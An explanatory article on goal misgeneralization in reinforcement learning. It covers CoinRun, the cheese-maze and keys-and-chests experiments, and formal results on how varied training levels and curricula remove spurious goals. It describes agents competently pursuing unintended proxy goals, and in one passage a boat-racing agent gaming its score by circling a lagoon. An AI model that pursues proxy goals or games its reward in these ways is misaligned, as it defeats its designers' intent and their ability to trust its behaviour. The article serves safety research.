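# Curriculum learning and varied training environments as defences against spurious goals

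## What is a spurious goal, and why does a correct reward not prevent one?

Curriculum learning and varied training environments are two ways to shape what an artificial agent learns by choosing the situations in which it practises. Engineers adopted both mainly to make agents learn faster and cope better with unfamiliar conditions. They are also relevant to a narrower problem, in which an agent learns to pursue the wrong goal even though its designers rewarded it correctly.

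The problem arises when some other feature of the training situations predicts the reward as well as the designer's goal does. If a coin always lies at the right-hand end of a video-game level, then "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earn the same reward, and an agent may learn either. What the designer wants the agent to pursue is the intended goal. A different goal that earns about the same reward in training, but leads elsewhere in new situations, is a spurious goal. (Many papers call it a proxy goal.)

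### Agents, levels and curricula

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, now usually a neural network, by trial and error. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard setup. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a reward function gives a number, the reward. The agent picks actions according to its policy, which in general gives a probability for each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, or one play-through. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

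Training pushes the policy towards actions that led to high returns in the situations the agent met. It never copies the reward function into the agent, and whatever goal the agent ends up with is a by-product of this process.

Modern experiments seldom use one fixed environment. In procedural generation, an algorithm builds a practically endless supply of levels. A level is one instance of the environment, such as one maze layout with one position for the cheese. The training distribution sets how likely each level is during training, and the deployment distribution sets how likely each level is afterwards. An agent can look flawless on the training distribution and go badly wrong when the deployment distribution differs.

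Domain randomization is the simplest way to vary the environment. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train a robot's object detector only on simulated images. They randomized the textures, lighting and camera position, hoping that the real world would be just one more variation for the network. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average. In reinforcement learning, the term now covers training on levels drawn at random from any fixed distribution.

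A curriculum is any rule that decides which tasks or levels the agent trains on, and in what order. Narvekar and colleagues give the example of Quick Chess, which teaches children chess through a series of smaller games. The first uses only pawns on a five-by-five board, the next uses pawns and a king, and later games build up to full chess. A designer can write the whole sequence in advance or let an algorithm adapt it as the agent learns.

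### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game built to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left, the coin is at the far right, and between them are obstacles and enemies that kill on contact. The designers put the coin at the end to follow the convention of platform games, and did not intend it as a trap.

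Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels of the game for 200 million time steps. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else, and the coin always lay against the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin lay at a random spot it could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin, often jumping straight past it, and carried on to the end of the level. The behaviour recurred when the team repeated the training from different random starting points.

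The reward was correct. In both training and the test, the agent received reward only for collecting coins, and its return in the test was low because it failed to collect them.

The coin had a slight effect on what the agent did. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible, and their agent missed it somewhat less often. Still, "move right" describes the agent's behaviour far better than "get the coin".

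Running to the right-hand end of the level could also mean that the agent had learned to go to the wall, since the coin in training always lay beside a tall wall. To test whether the agent was seeking the wall or just moving right, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent seeking the wall should stop there, or turn back after overshooting. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

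The wall did affect another part of the same agent. Agents of this type have two outputs: the policy (or actor), which picks the moves, and the critic, which estimates the value of the current state, meaning the return expected from there on. The policy learns from the critic's estimates during training but doesn't use them in play. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, but the policy kept moving the agent forward.

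So the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither relied on the coin. Langosco and colleagues call the policy's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They conclude that even a critic that had learned the true value of every state would not guarantee a policy with the intended goal.

A plausible reason the actor and the critic settle on different goals is that they have different jobs. The actor chooses moves, and almost anywhere in a CoinRun level, most of what it needs to know is that the way forward is to the right. The critic estimates how much reward is coming and how soon, which is easier with a sign that the end is near, such as the wall. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) offers some support. When the actor and the critic had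 separate networks, the actor's came to specialise in information relevant to choosing actions, and the critic's in information about value and about how the environment changes. Langosco's actor and critic shared most of their network, so their different jobs can only be part of the explanation.

A later experiment suggests that the agent barely represented the coin internally. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a CoinRun agent in the usual way and let it call on an expert whenever it was unsure what to do. It called most often at the far right wall, where the coin should have been, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. They then trained a separate controller, on the test levels themselves, to decide when the expert should take over. Given the raw image, the controller called the expert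 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Given only the agent's internal features, it called 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features do not represent the coin. This is slightly at odds with the finding that Langosco's agent hit the coin more often than chance would explain. However, the two agents came from different training runs, and on either account the coin had very little influence on what the agent did.

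### Competent failure, plain failure and a bad reward

This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a spurious goal. Two other kinds of failure look similar at first but have different remedies.

An agent can fail in a new environment because its skills break, which is a failure of capability, or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues illustrate the first in their conference slides with a CoinRun agent whose view of the game they corrupted by changing the contrast. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert companion visited them in the right order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside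 down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent navigated well but kept incurring penalties it could observe, because it had learned to follow its companion.

That agent would have scored higher by standing still. An incompetent agent in this game usually scores around zero, while the competent one with the wrong goal scored far below zero. The main reason to treat goal misgeneralization as a separate problem is that a skilled agent can get much further in the wrong direction. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) traces the distinction to a 2018 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which separated "benign" failures to generalize, where the agent acts incompetently, from "malign" ones, where it competently pursues something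 unintended.

Langosco and colleagues also give the distinction a mathematical form. Take the path $\tau$ that the agent traced through the test environment, and compare two explanations of it. On the first, the agent was pursuing some reward function $R$. On the second, it was a "device", a fixed rule $d$ for turning observations into actions with no aim behind it. Averaging over the candidates for each gives

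$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d),$$

where each $\eta$ is a prior, the weight that a candidate gets before anyone has seen the path. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ holds on average over its paths. In words: it does badly, and pursuit of some goal is still the better explanation of how it moves.

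Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on constructed paths in a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that the mover was goal-directed. For paths that wandered at random until they happened on a memorized route, it gave 0.07. They concede that the calculation becomes intractable in anything much larger than a grid, so in practice people judge by watching the agent. Shah and colleagues propose a looser test, which adds that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task. Both definitions concern behaviour, and neither requires the agent to want anything or to hold a representation of its goal.

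The other related failure is a wrongly specified reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

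The boat did what its reward encouraged, so rewriting the reward would help. Rewriting it would not help the CoinRun agent, which did something unrewarded and scored badly, because its reward of 10 for the coin was already correct. In practice, the distinction can be less clear. A designer may choose a reward that works in training but turns out to be a poor proxy elsewhere, and the resulting failure can look much the same from outside.

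### How variation helps to create the problem

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. A spurious goal must correlate with the intended goal during training but diverge from it later, and the training environment must be varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over to new situations. The second condition complicates the use of variety as a defence, because goal misgeneralization itself requires some variety.

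*Understanding RL Vision* reports that CoinRun agents trained with little variety, on only 100 levels, completed more than 99.9% of those levels but about 62 to 64% of levels they had not seen. Such an agent relied on features that focused on irrelevant background objects, and its value estimate rose so smoothly that it seemed to have memorized how many steps were left. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed about 99% of unseen levels. In the original CoinRun experiments, Cobbe and colleagues had already found substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000 training levels and a noticeable amount even with 16,000.

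The same pattern appears in other games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games that includes CoinRun, and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on the levels they had trained on. Agents trained on a single fixed sequence of levels became competent at the first several, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

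An agent like that has no spurious goal worth worrying about, because it cannot reliably get anywhere in a new level. Langosco's agent could. The 100,000 varied levels are what carried it safely past the enemies and on to the wrong place. What varied in those levels was the layout: the platforms, the pits, the enemies. The coin's place at the end never changed. So the training was rich in the kind of variety that builds skill, and had none of the kind that would have told the coin apart from the end of the level. (Putting the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels changes the result a great deal.)

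Both requirements are easy to meet. Almost any realistic task calls for varied training, and complex environments contain many features that happen to correlate with success. Meeting both does not make the failure inevitable, because the agent might still learn the intended goal instead of the spurious one.

### What decides between goals that fit equally well

Suppose that a coin-seeking policy and a right-running policy collect the same return in every training level. Their average return over the training distribution is then also the same, however the levels are weighted, so the reward provides no basis for preferring one policy to the other. This is why a correct reward is not enough. The reward function scores the two policies differently in a level where the coin lies in the middle, but that difference cannot shape the agent if training includes no such level.

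Shah and colleagues explain that two settings of a network's parameters can both perform well on the training data but differ on new data. They say that which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters, and on inductive bias. Inductive bias is the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Chance seems to have played a small part in CoinRun, given how consistently the agents ran to the right.

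There are two general reasons to expect the bias to favour a spurious goal. The first is simplicity. Both goals in CoinRun require the agent to jump gaps and dodge enemies. Going for the coin also requires it to find the coin, which takes up very few pixels, and steer by it, and this extra work brought no extra reward in training. *Understanding RL Vision* notes that solving CoinRun takes little visual ability, and that an agent can get by on small configurations of pixels. The same thing happens in image classifiers and other networks that learn from labelled examples, where it is usually called shortcut learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues draw this comparison, but here the shortcut is a goal, which the agent can pursue with all its skill.

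The second reason is that a spurious goal is often denser, meaning that the agent meets it more often on the way to a reward. Langosco and colleagues show this with a maze in which opening a chest earns a reward and uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. The number of keys limited the reward, so an agent did well if it gathered every key it could find and sometimes visited chests. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory, in the corner of the screen.

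They compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favours genetic fitness, yet people care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants. Food is a more immediate target than descendants, and for most of the past, pursuing it served much the same end. According to earlier work they cite, agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained to pursue a suitable proxy than when trained on the true reward itself. If so, an agent may reach a high score faster during training by pursuing a spurious goal than by pursuing the intended one.

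Which spurious goal an agent will learn is harder to predict. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that their maze agents tended to follow an object's shape more than its colour, whereas an agent in one of Langosco's mazes usually went by colour. The bias can therefore change with the details of the set-up, which makes it risky for a designer to rely on it to pick the intended goal.

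More training of the same kind does not help either. A million more CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end would make the agent better at completing levels but leave the two goals exactly as hard to tell apart. Training can separate them only if the two goals earn different rewards in some levels.

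## How does varying the environment remove a spurious goal?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this question with a mouse in a maze, which gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese and nothing for anything else. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that goes to the corner gets as much reward there as one that goes to the cheese. The remedy is to put the cheese somewhere else in some mazes.

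### What one training update does

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) explains that training strengthens actions that led to high returns, and that the usual policy gradient methods also weaken those that led to low ones. When the cheese is in the corner, a mouse that heads for the cheese and a mouse that heads for the corner make the same moves and get the same reward. The update therefore strengthens whatever part of the network produced those moves, whether it responds to the cheese or to the corner.

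When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that runs to the corner and stays there gets nothing. The update now makes the run to the corner less likely in mazes like this one. If the mouse sometimes stumbles on the cheese, the update also makes the moves that led there more likely. (It does need to stumble on it sometimes, because otherwise there is no successful run to reinforce.)

Unusual mazes can counteract a spurious habit even when they are rare. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 98% of mazes and the mouse always runs to the corner. Training then strengthens the habit 98 times for every 2 times it weakens it, but the updates can differ in size. Many algorithms use the advantage instead of the raw return. The advantage is the return minus the critic's prediction of it. If that prediction doesn't depend on where the cheese is, it will approach the average return of about 0.98. A success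 in an ordinary maze then has an advantage of only 0.02, while a failure in an unusual maze has an advantage of −0.98, which is 49 times as large in magnitude.

Over many mazes, these pushes cancel out exactly (0.98 × 0.02 on one side, 0.02 × 0.98 on the other), so a network that could not detect the cheese would stay as it was. One that can detect it can improve by running to the corner only when the cheese is there. So even a few unusual mazes push training towards a policy that depends on the cheese.

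Suau proves a general version of this effect. Among situations that the agent's internal representation represents as the same, the advantage gives more weight to rarer combinations of situation and action. In three simple environments, agents trained with advantages coped when they had to leave their usual path, unlike agents trained on returns with nothing subtracted.

### Which levels separate the two goals

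Abdel Sadek and colleagues define exactly which levels can provide this signal. Let $R$ be the intended goal and $\tilde R$ the spurious goal, each written as a reward function. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ if $R$ sets the rewards. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the spurious goal is also optimal for the intended goal:

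$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy $\tilde\pi$ that is optimal for the spurious goal falls short of the best possible intended return by more than $C$:

$$V^R(\tilde\pi;\theta)\;<\;\max_{\pi}V^R(\pi;\theta)-C.$$

The constant $C$ sets how much pursuing the spurious goal must reduce performance before a level counts as distinguishing. If $C$ is zero, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. If $C$ is larger, some levels are neither, because pursuing the spurious goal reduces performance there by less than the required amount.

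Both definitions concern the intended reward that a policy loses by pursuing the spurious goal. They don't cover how far the policy falls short of the spurious goal when it pursues the intended one, because training rewards only the intended goal. A policy that gives up the corner to get the cheese therefore loses no reward.

In the maze, a level with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing because the shortest path to the cheese is also the shortest path to the corner. This is still true if walls cut the mouse off from the corner, since every policy then scores zero on both goals. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, because the mouse could go to the corner and sit there until the episode ends after 128 steps. Moving the cheese does not help if the mouse cannot reach its new place, because every policy then earns an intended return of zero and the level provides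 no signal.

The words "at least one policy" mean that a distinguishing level penalizes some ways of pursuing the spurious goal, but not necessarily all of them. For example, the corner goal rewards only the first visit to the corner, so a mouse that touched the corner and then went to get the cheese would also pursue it perfectly. That mouse would lose only a little intended return, because of the delay.

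### How imperfect training leaves room for the wrong goal

In the formal setting, the share of distinguishing levels is $\alpha$ in training and a larger share, $\beta$, in deployment. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1, because the agent then rarely encounters a level that separates the goals until it is deployed.

Training also never finds a perfect policy, so the setting allows it to produce any policy whose average return on the training distribution is within a slack $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

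Theorem 1 uses returns scaled from 0 to 1. It shows that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one policy within the slack pursues the spurious goal optimally throughout deployment, and its intended return there is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible.

The proof constructs such a policy. In every level, let $\tilde\pi$ do what is optimal for the spurious goal, and in the distinguishing levels let it do so in a way that costs more than $C$. In the non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, by definition. In the distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, because returns run from 0 to 1, and those levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training. Its average return in training is therefore at least

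$$V^{R}_{\text{best}}-\alpha\;\ge\;V^{R}_{\text{best}}-\varepsilon,$$

which puts it within the slack. In deployment it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels, so it loses more than $\beta C$ on average.

Suppose that 2% of the training mazes are distinguishing ($\alpha=0.02$) and training gets within 0.05 of the best return ($\varepsilon=0.05$). A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.02 on average, even if it fails in every distinguishing maze, so this level of training cannot rule it out. If 90% of the mazes in deployment are distinguishing and each failure lowers the return by more than 0.8, the same mouse loses more than 0.72 on average there.

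If the share of distinguishing mazes rises to 30%, a mouse that gets nothing in those mazes, when it could have got the full return of 1, loses 0.30 on average. That is six times the slack, so training that gets within 0.05 of the best return cannot produce this mouse.

The size of each failure matters as much as the share. The average loss is $\alpha$ times the average loss in a distinguishing maze, so if the mouse loses only 0.1 in each of these mazes by going to the corner first, its average loss at a 30% share is 0.03, which is within the slack. A partly wrong policy can also survive. A mouse that ran to the corner in one in six of the distinguishing mazes, and got no reward in those, would lose 0.05 on average, which is just within the slack. If those happened to be the mazes that resembled deployment, the high average in training would be weak evidence that the mouse would do well once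 deployed.

Lowering $\varepsilon$ through better training can also exclude the wrong goal, but only if some levels are distinguishing. When $\alpha=0$, the condition $\alpha\le\varepsilon$ holds even if training is perfect ($\varepsilon=0$). Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a broader result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. Suppose the two goals lead to very different results somewhere else. A training method that could produce any agent that is optimal in training could then produce one that pursues the wrong goal there.

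### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 proves that goal misgeneralization is possible, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that it does not model inductive bias. The theorem shows that a corner-seeking policy lies within the slack, but cheese-seeking policies do too, and it does not establish how likely training is to find either kind. An agent could learn the intended goal even with $\alpha$ well below $\varepsilon$. Experiments are needed to determine how small a share is enough in practice.

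A designer also can't look up $\varepsilon$, because it depends on how far training has progressed. There is some reason to think that a network will pass through the spurious goal on its way to a good policy. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a mouse in a simplified version of the cheese maze, an open grid of 11 by 11 squares. In one run they placed the cheese at random in 60% of the levels and in the corner in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay on a shortest path there. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. Each stage lasted a long time and gave way quickly to the next.

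So more than half the levels were distinguishing, and training that stopped in the middle would still have produced a corner-seeking mouse. Elliott and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between performance and simplicity. Their measure of performance is regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the return the policy gets. Take a simple policy with regret $G_1$ and complexity $\lambda_1$, and a more complex one with lower regret $G_2$ and higher complexity $\lambda_2$. After $n$ play-throughs, their theory favours the simple policy roughly as long as

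$$\frac{n}{\log n}\,(G_1-G_2)\;<\;\lambda_2-\lambda_1.$$

The left side grows with training, so the better policy eventually replaces the simple one. But if the simple policy fails only on levels that distinguish the two goals, the difference in regret is proportional to the share of those levels. Under this formula, halving that share slightly more than doubles the training needed before the intended goal replaces the spurious one.

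The theory describes an idealized learner, and exactly how it relates to the training of real networks is an open problem. The experiments fit its main prediction, though. Across 25 runs with the same settings, the estimated complexity averaged about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. With some other settings, including a 70% share of random placements and less discounting of late rewards, the mouse skipped the corner stage.

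The defence also rests on two practical assumptions, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues spell out. The designer must be able to train the agent in distinguishing levels, though without needing to know what the spurious goal is, and the reward must be correct in those levels. The second assumption is easy to satisfy in the cheese example and harder to satisfy elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. The correct label and the label the engineer would give differ only on code that fools the engineer, and there the engineer's label would reward the wrong answer.

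### Why more variety can leave the goals tied

In these terms, every CoinRun level with the coin at the right-hand end is non-distinguishing, however its obstacles are arranged. The share $\alpha$ is therefore zero for a training set of only such levels, whatever its size, and Langosco and colleagues concluded that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

In a replication reported in *CoinRun* (2023), varying the levels but not the coin's position achieved little. An agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the researchers moved it, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the 3.63-percentage-point difference may come simply from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it kept moving right after passing the coin. By contrast, when Shah and colleagues widened the range of coin positions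 in training, their agent became robust to changes in the coin's position.

Varying how the game looks does not distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of running to the right. In the original CoinRun experiments, Cobbe and colleagues covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours. Their agents did better on unseen levels, but the rectangles did not change where the reward was. If anything, a rectangle that happens to hide the coin slightly favours running to the right, which still earns the reward when the coin is invisible.

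The same tie arises in inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm is used to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues point out that if the behaviour is optimal under two different reward functions, the algorithm cannot determine which is the real one. Distinguishing them requires observing a situation in which the two reward functions call for different behaviour, so more observations of the same situations do not help.

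Whether a change to the environment is useful depends on which two goals it has to separate. Removing the wall at the end of a CoinRun level separates "go to the wall" from "move right", but if the coin stays at the end, this does not separate "move right" from "get the coin". Moving the coin away from the end separates "get the coin" from both other goals.

Even a well-chosen set of levels may not be enough if the agent's own habits keep it out of the situations where a spurious goal would fail. Suau illustrates this with a corridor that has a key near one end and a door at the other. The agent gets a reward for reaching the door with the key, and it always starts close to the key. Once it has learned to fetch the key first, it always has the key when it is further along the corridor, so it can go by its location alone and ignore whether it has the key. If such an agent starts next to the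 door, it will go straight there without the key and fail. The agent's routine, not the corridor's layout, created the link between location and having the key, and starting some episodes near the door would break it.

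## How much variation has been enough in experiments?

A designer who knows that the coin has to move also needs to know how often and how far to move it. Several teams have studied this by training agents with different amounts of variation and testing them all in the same conditions.

### Moving the coin in 2% of levels

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels that had the coin in a random place. They then tested each agent on levels where the coin was always placed randomly, and counted how often it missed the coin and ran on to the end. An agent trained with random coins in just 2% of its levels did this roughly a third as often as an agent trained with none. Larger shares reduced the rate further. In the team's usual training set of 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels.

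An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it sometimes, so a miss rate well below 100% can mean complete goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues therefore compared their agents' miss rates with the miss rate for an invisible coin. Their agent trained without randomly placed coins did only slightly better than this baseline. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and their agent scored nearly the same whether the coin was visible or invisible.

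Langosco and colleagues tested no share of randomly placed coins between 0 and 2%, so their experiment does not show how small a share would have worked. A 2% share greatly reduced the failure but did not eliminate it, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues later cited it as a share that prevents goal misgeneralization. Agents also died or got stuck somewhat more often as the share of randomly placed coins grew, so the added variation may have slightly hurt their performance.

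### Moving it only a short way

Shah and colleagues varied the distance instead of the frequency, placing the coin within a final stretch of the level that they lengthened from one agent to the next. Using the rightmost 20% was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in the level. They averaged over 10 training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. This 20% is a share of the level's length, so it can't be compared with the 2% above. In most of these training levels, the coin was at least slightly short of the end.

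A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues gave a less encouraging result. They trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner, and varied the size of the region from 1 (the corner itself) to 16. They then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the corner is an imperfect guide to the cheese whenever the region is larger than a single square.

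The share of levels with the cheese outside the corner can't explain this. If the region is a square with sides of length $n$ and the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere in it, the cheese is outside the corner in $1-1/n^2$ of the levels, which is already 75% for $n=2$ and about 94% for $n=4$. But a mouse that goes to the corner first still loses little reward, because it ends up a few steps from the cheese and can collect it after a short delay. No training maze has the cheese in the far half, so training never penalizes a habit of heading for the corner and looking for cheese there.

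A short stretch was enough in CoinRun, probably because the view scrolls with the character, which makes a coin near the end of the level look much like one in the middle. In the maze, the agent sees the whole layout at once, so cheese in the lower left appears in a part of the picture where the agent has never seen any.

### Episodes that outlast the monsters

Shah and colleagues also built a game in which the training episodes didn't vary enough in length. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Collecting an apple earns a reward of 1, and running into a monster without a shield gives a reward of -1. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain, and on apples once the monsters are gone.

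The team trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps (train25, train100 and train200) and tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so for train25, always preferring shields to apples was nearly as good as preferring shields only while monsters remained.

Late in the test episodes, the agents had often destroyed every monster. Train25 still kept collecting shields, and collected fewer apples as a result. Train100 and train200 behaved almost identically. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random.

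Train25, like the other agents, trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its performance had levelled off. It received rewards for apples and never for shields, so its experience contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. Its behaviour in the test fell between them, with somewhat fewer shields and more apples than a pure shield-collector would have gathered.

The experiment tested only three episode lengths, so it shows only that the necessary length is between 25 and 100 steps. The paper doesn't report what share of situations were monster-free, so the result can't be compared with the 2% from CoinRun. The remedy didn't require a new kind of level, because longer episodes let the agent reach the situations that its own success creates.

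### Three mazes with a controlled share

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels over a much wider range. They built three maze games, each with one generator for ordinary levels and another whose levels are mostly distinguishing, and mixed levels from the two in chosen proportions. Cheese in the Corner is the maze from the previous section, and the other two are adapted from mazes by Langosco and colleagues. The last column of the table gives the share that was enough under domain randomization.

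| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Spurious goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys as well as chests | About 10% |

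All three games use a 13-by-13 grid with walls scattered at random. In Cheese on a Dish, reaching either the cheese or the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish when the cheese is elsewhere gets no reward. Keys and Chests rewards the mouse only for opening chests, as in the original, so in a level with ten keys and three chests, most of the keys are useless.

The team tried drawing between 0.001% and 10% of training levels from the distinguishing generator, with 0 and 100% for comparison. Training lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, and the test used 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. Each round of training drew 256 new mazes. At a share of 10%, about 26 came from the distinguishing generator, and at 1% only two or three did. At 0.1%, more than three-quarters of rounds had none.

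Mice trained below the thresholds in the table did badly in the test but remained competent. They still scored well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish. For Keys and Chests, the team counted the keys the mouse was carrying, since it can't use more than three in a level with three chests. Here too, the mice trained on small shares collected too many.

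The 10% figure is coarse because the team tried no shares between 10% and 100%. The change is also more gradual than the word "threshold" suggests. For Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 copies of one maze, each with the cheese on a different square, and tested one trained mouse from each setting. Mice trained with a higher share of distinguishing levels generally found the cheese in more of the copies. Some mice still missed it on particular squares, which a good average score could easily hide.

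They also tried limiting the cheese to a region near the corner in the levels where it moved, much as Langosco and colleagues had done, but they still put it exactly in the corner in the remaining levels. Mice trained with domain randomization did badly at every region size. Widening the region apparently could not make up for moving the cheese in too few levels.

Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, the team extended domain randomization from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. At a share of 0.1%, the mouse gradually stopped going for the dish. At smaller shares, the extra training had diminishing returns and did not solve the problem. This is consistent with Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce the slack and so allow a smaller share to rule out the spurious goal. However, training for 7.5 times as long only lowered the necessary share from about 1% to about 0.1%.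 Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that adaptive curricula achieved more with less training.

### Why the thresholds differ

The clearest evidence comes from a change that did not alter the task. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse receives its view as a stack of grids, or channels, each showing where one kind of object is. The cheese has one channel, but in the main experiment the dish had six identical ones, which the team had added to make the dish easier to learn from.

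When the dish had a single input channel, domain randomization became fairly robust even at small shares. Adding channels made the mouse much more likely to go for the dish, although the mazes and rewards stayed the same. So the share needed depends on how strongly the network's inductive bias favours the spurious goal, and a detail of the input format can change that bias. In a realistic task, a designer would seldom know how strong this bias was.

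How much reward an agent loses by pursuing the spurious goal also matters, as the theory in the previous section predicts. A mouse that goes to the dish loses the whole reward, whereas one that gathers useless keys mostly loses time. These experiments discounted late rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so opening a chest 50 steps late reduces its value by only about 5%, provided that the episode doesn't end first. A distinguishing level in Keys and Chests can therefore provide a much weaker training signal against the spurious goal, which may be why the game needs more of them.

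That does not explain Cheese in the Corner, where a mouse that stays in the corner also loses everything. The two cheese games may require different amounts of new learning. In Cheese on a Dish, a mouse pursuing the spurious goal already has to find an object that moves from maze to maze, so it only has to switch to a different object. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse that always runs to the corner doesn't need to find any object, so it has to learn to look for the cheese almost entirely from the rare mazes where the cheese has moved.

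CoinRun may be easier for yet another reason. An agent that runs to the right will often bump into a coin in the middle of the level, which gives training a success to reinforce. A mouse that has settled in the corner will seldom stumble on cheese at the other end of the maze. (Neither of these last two explanations has been tested.)

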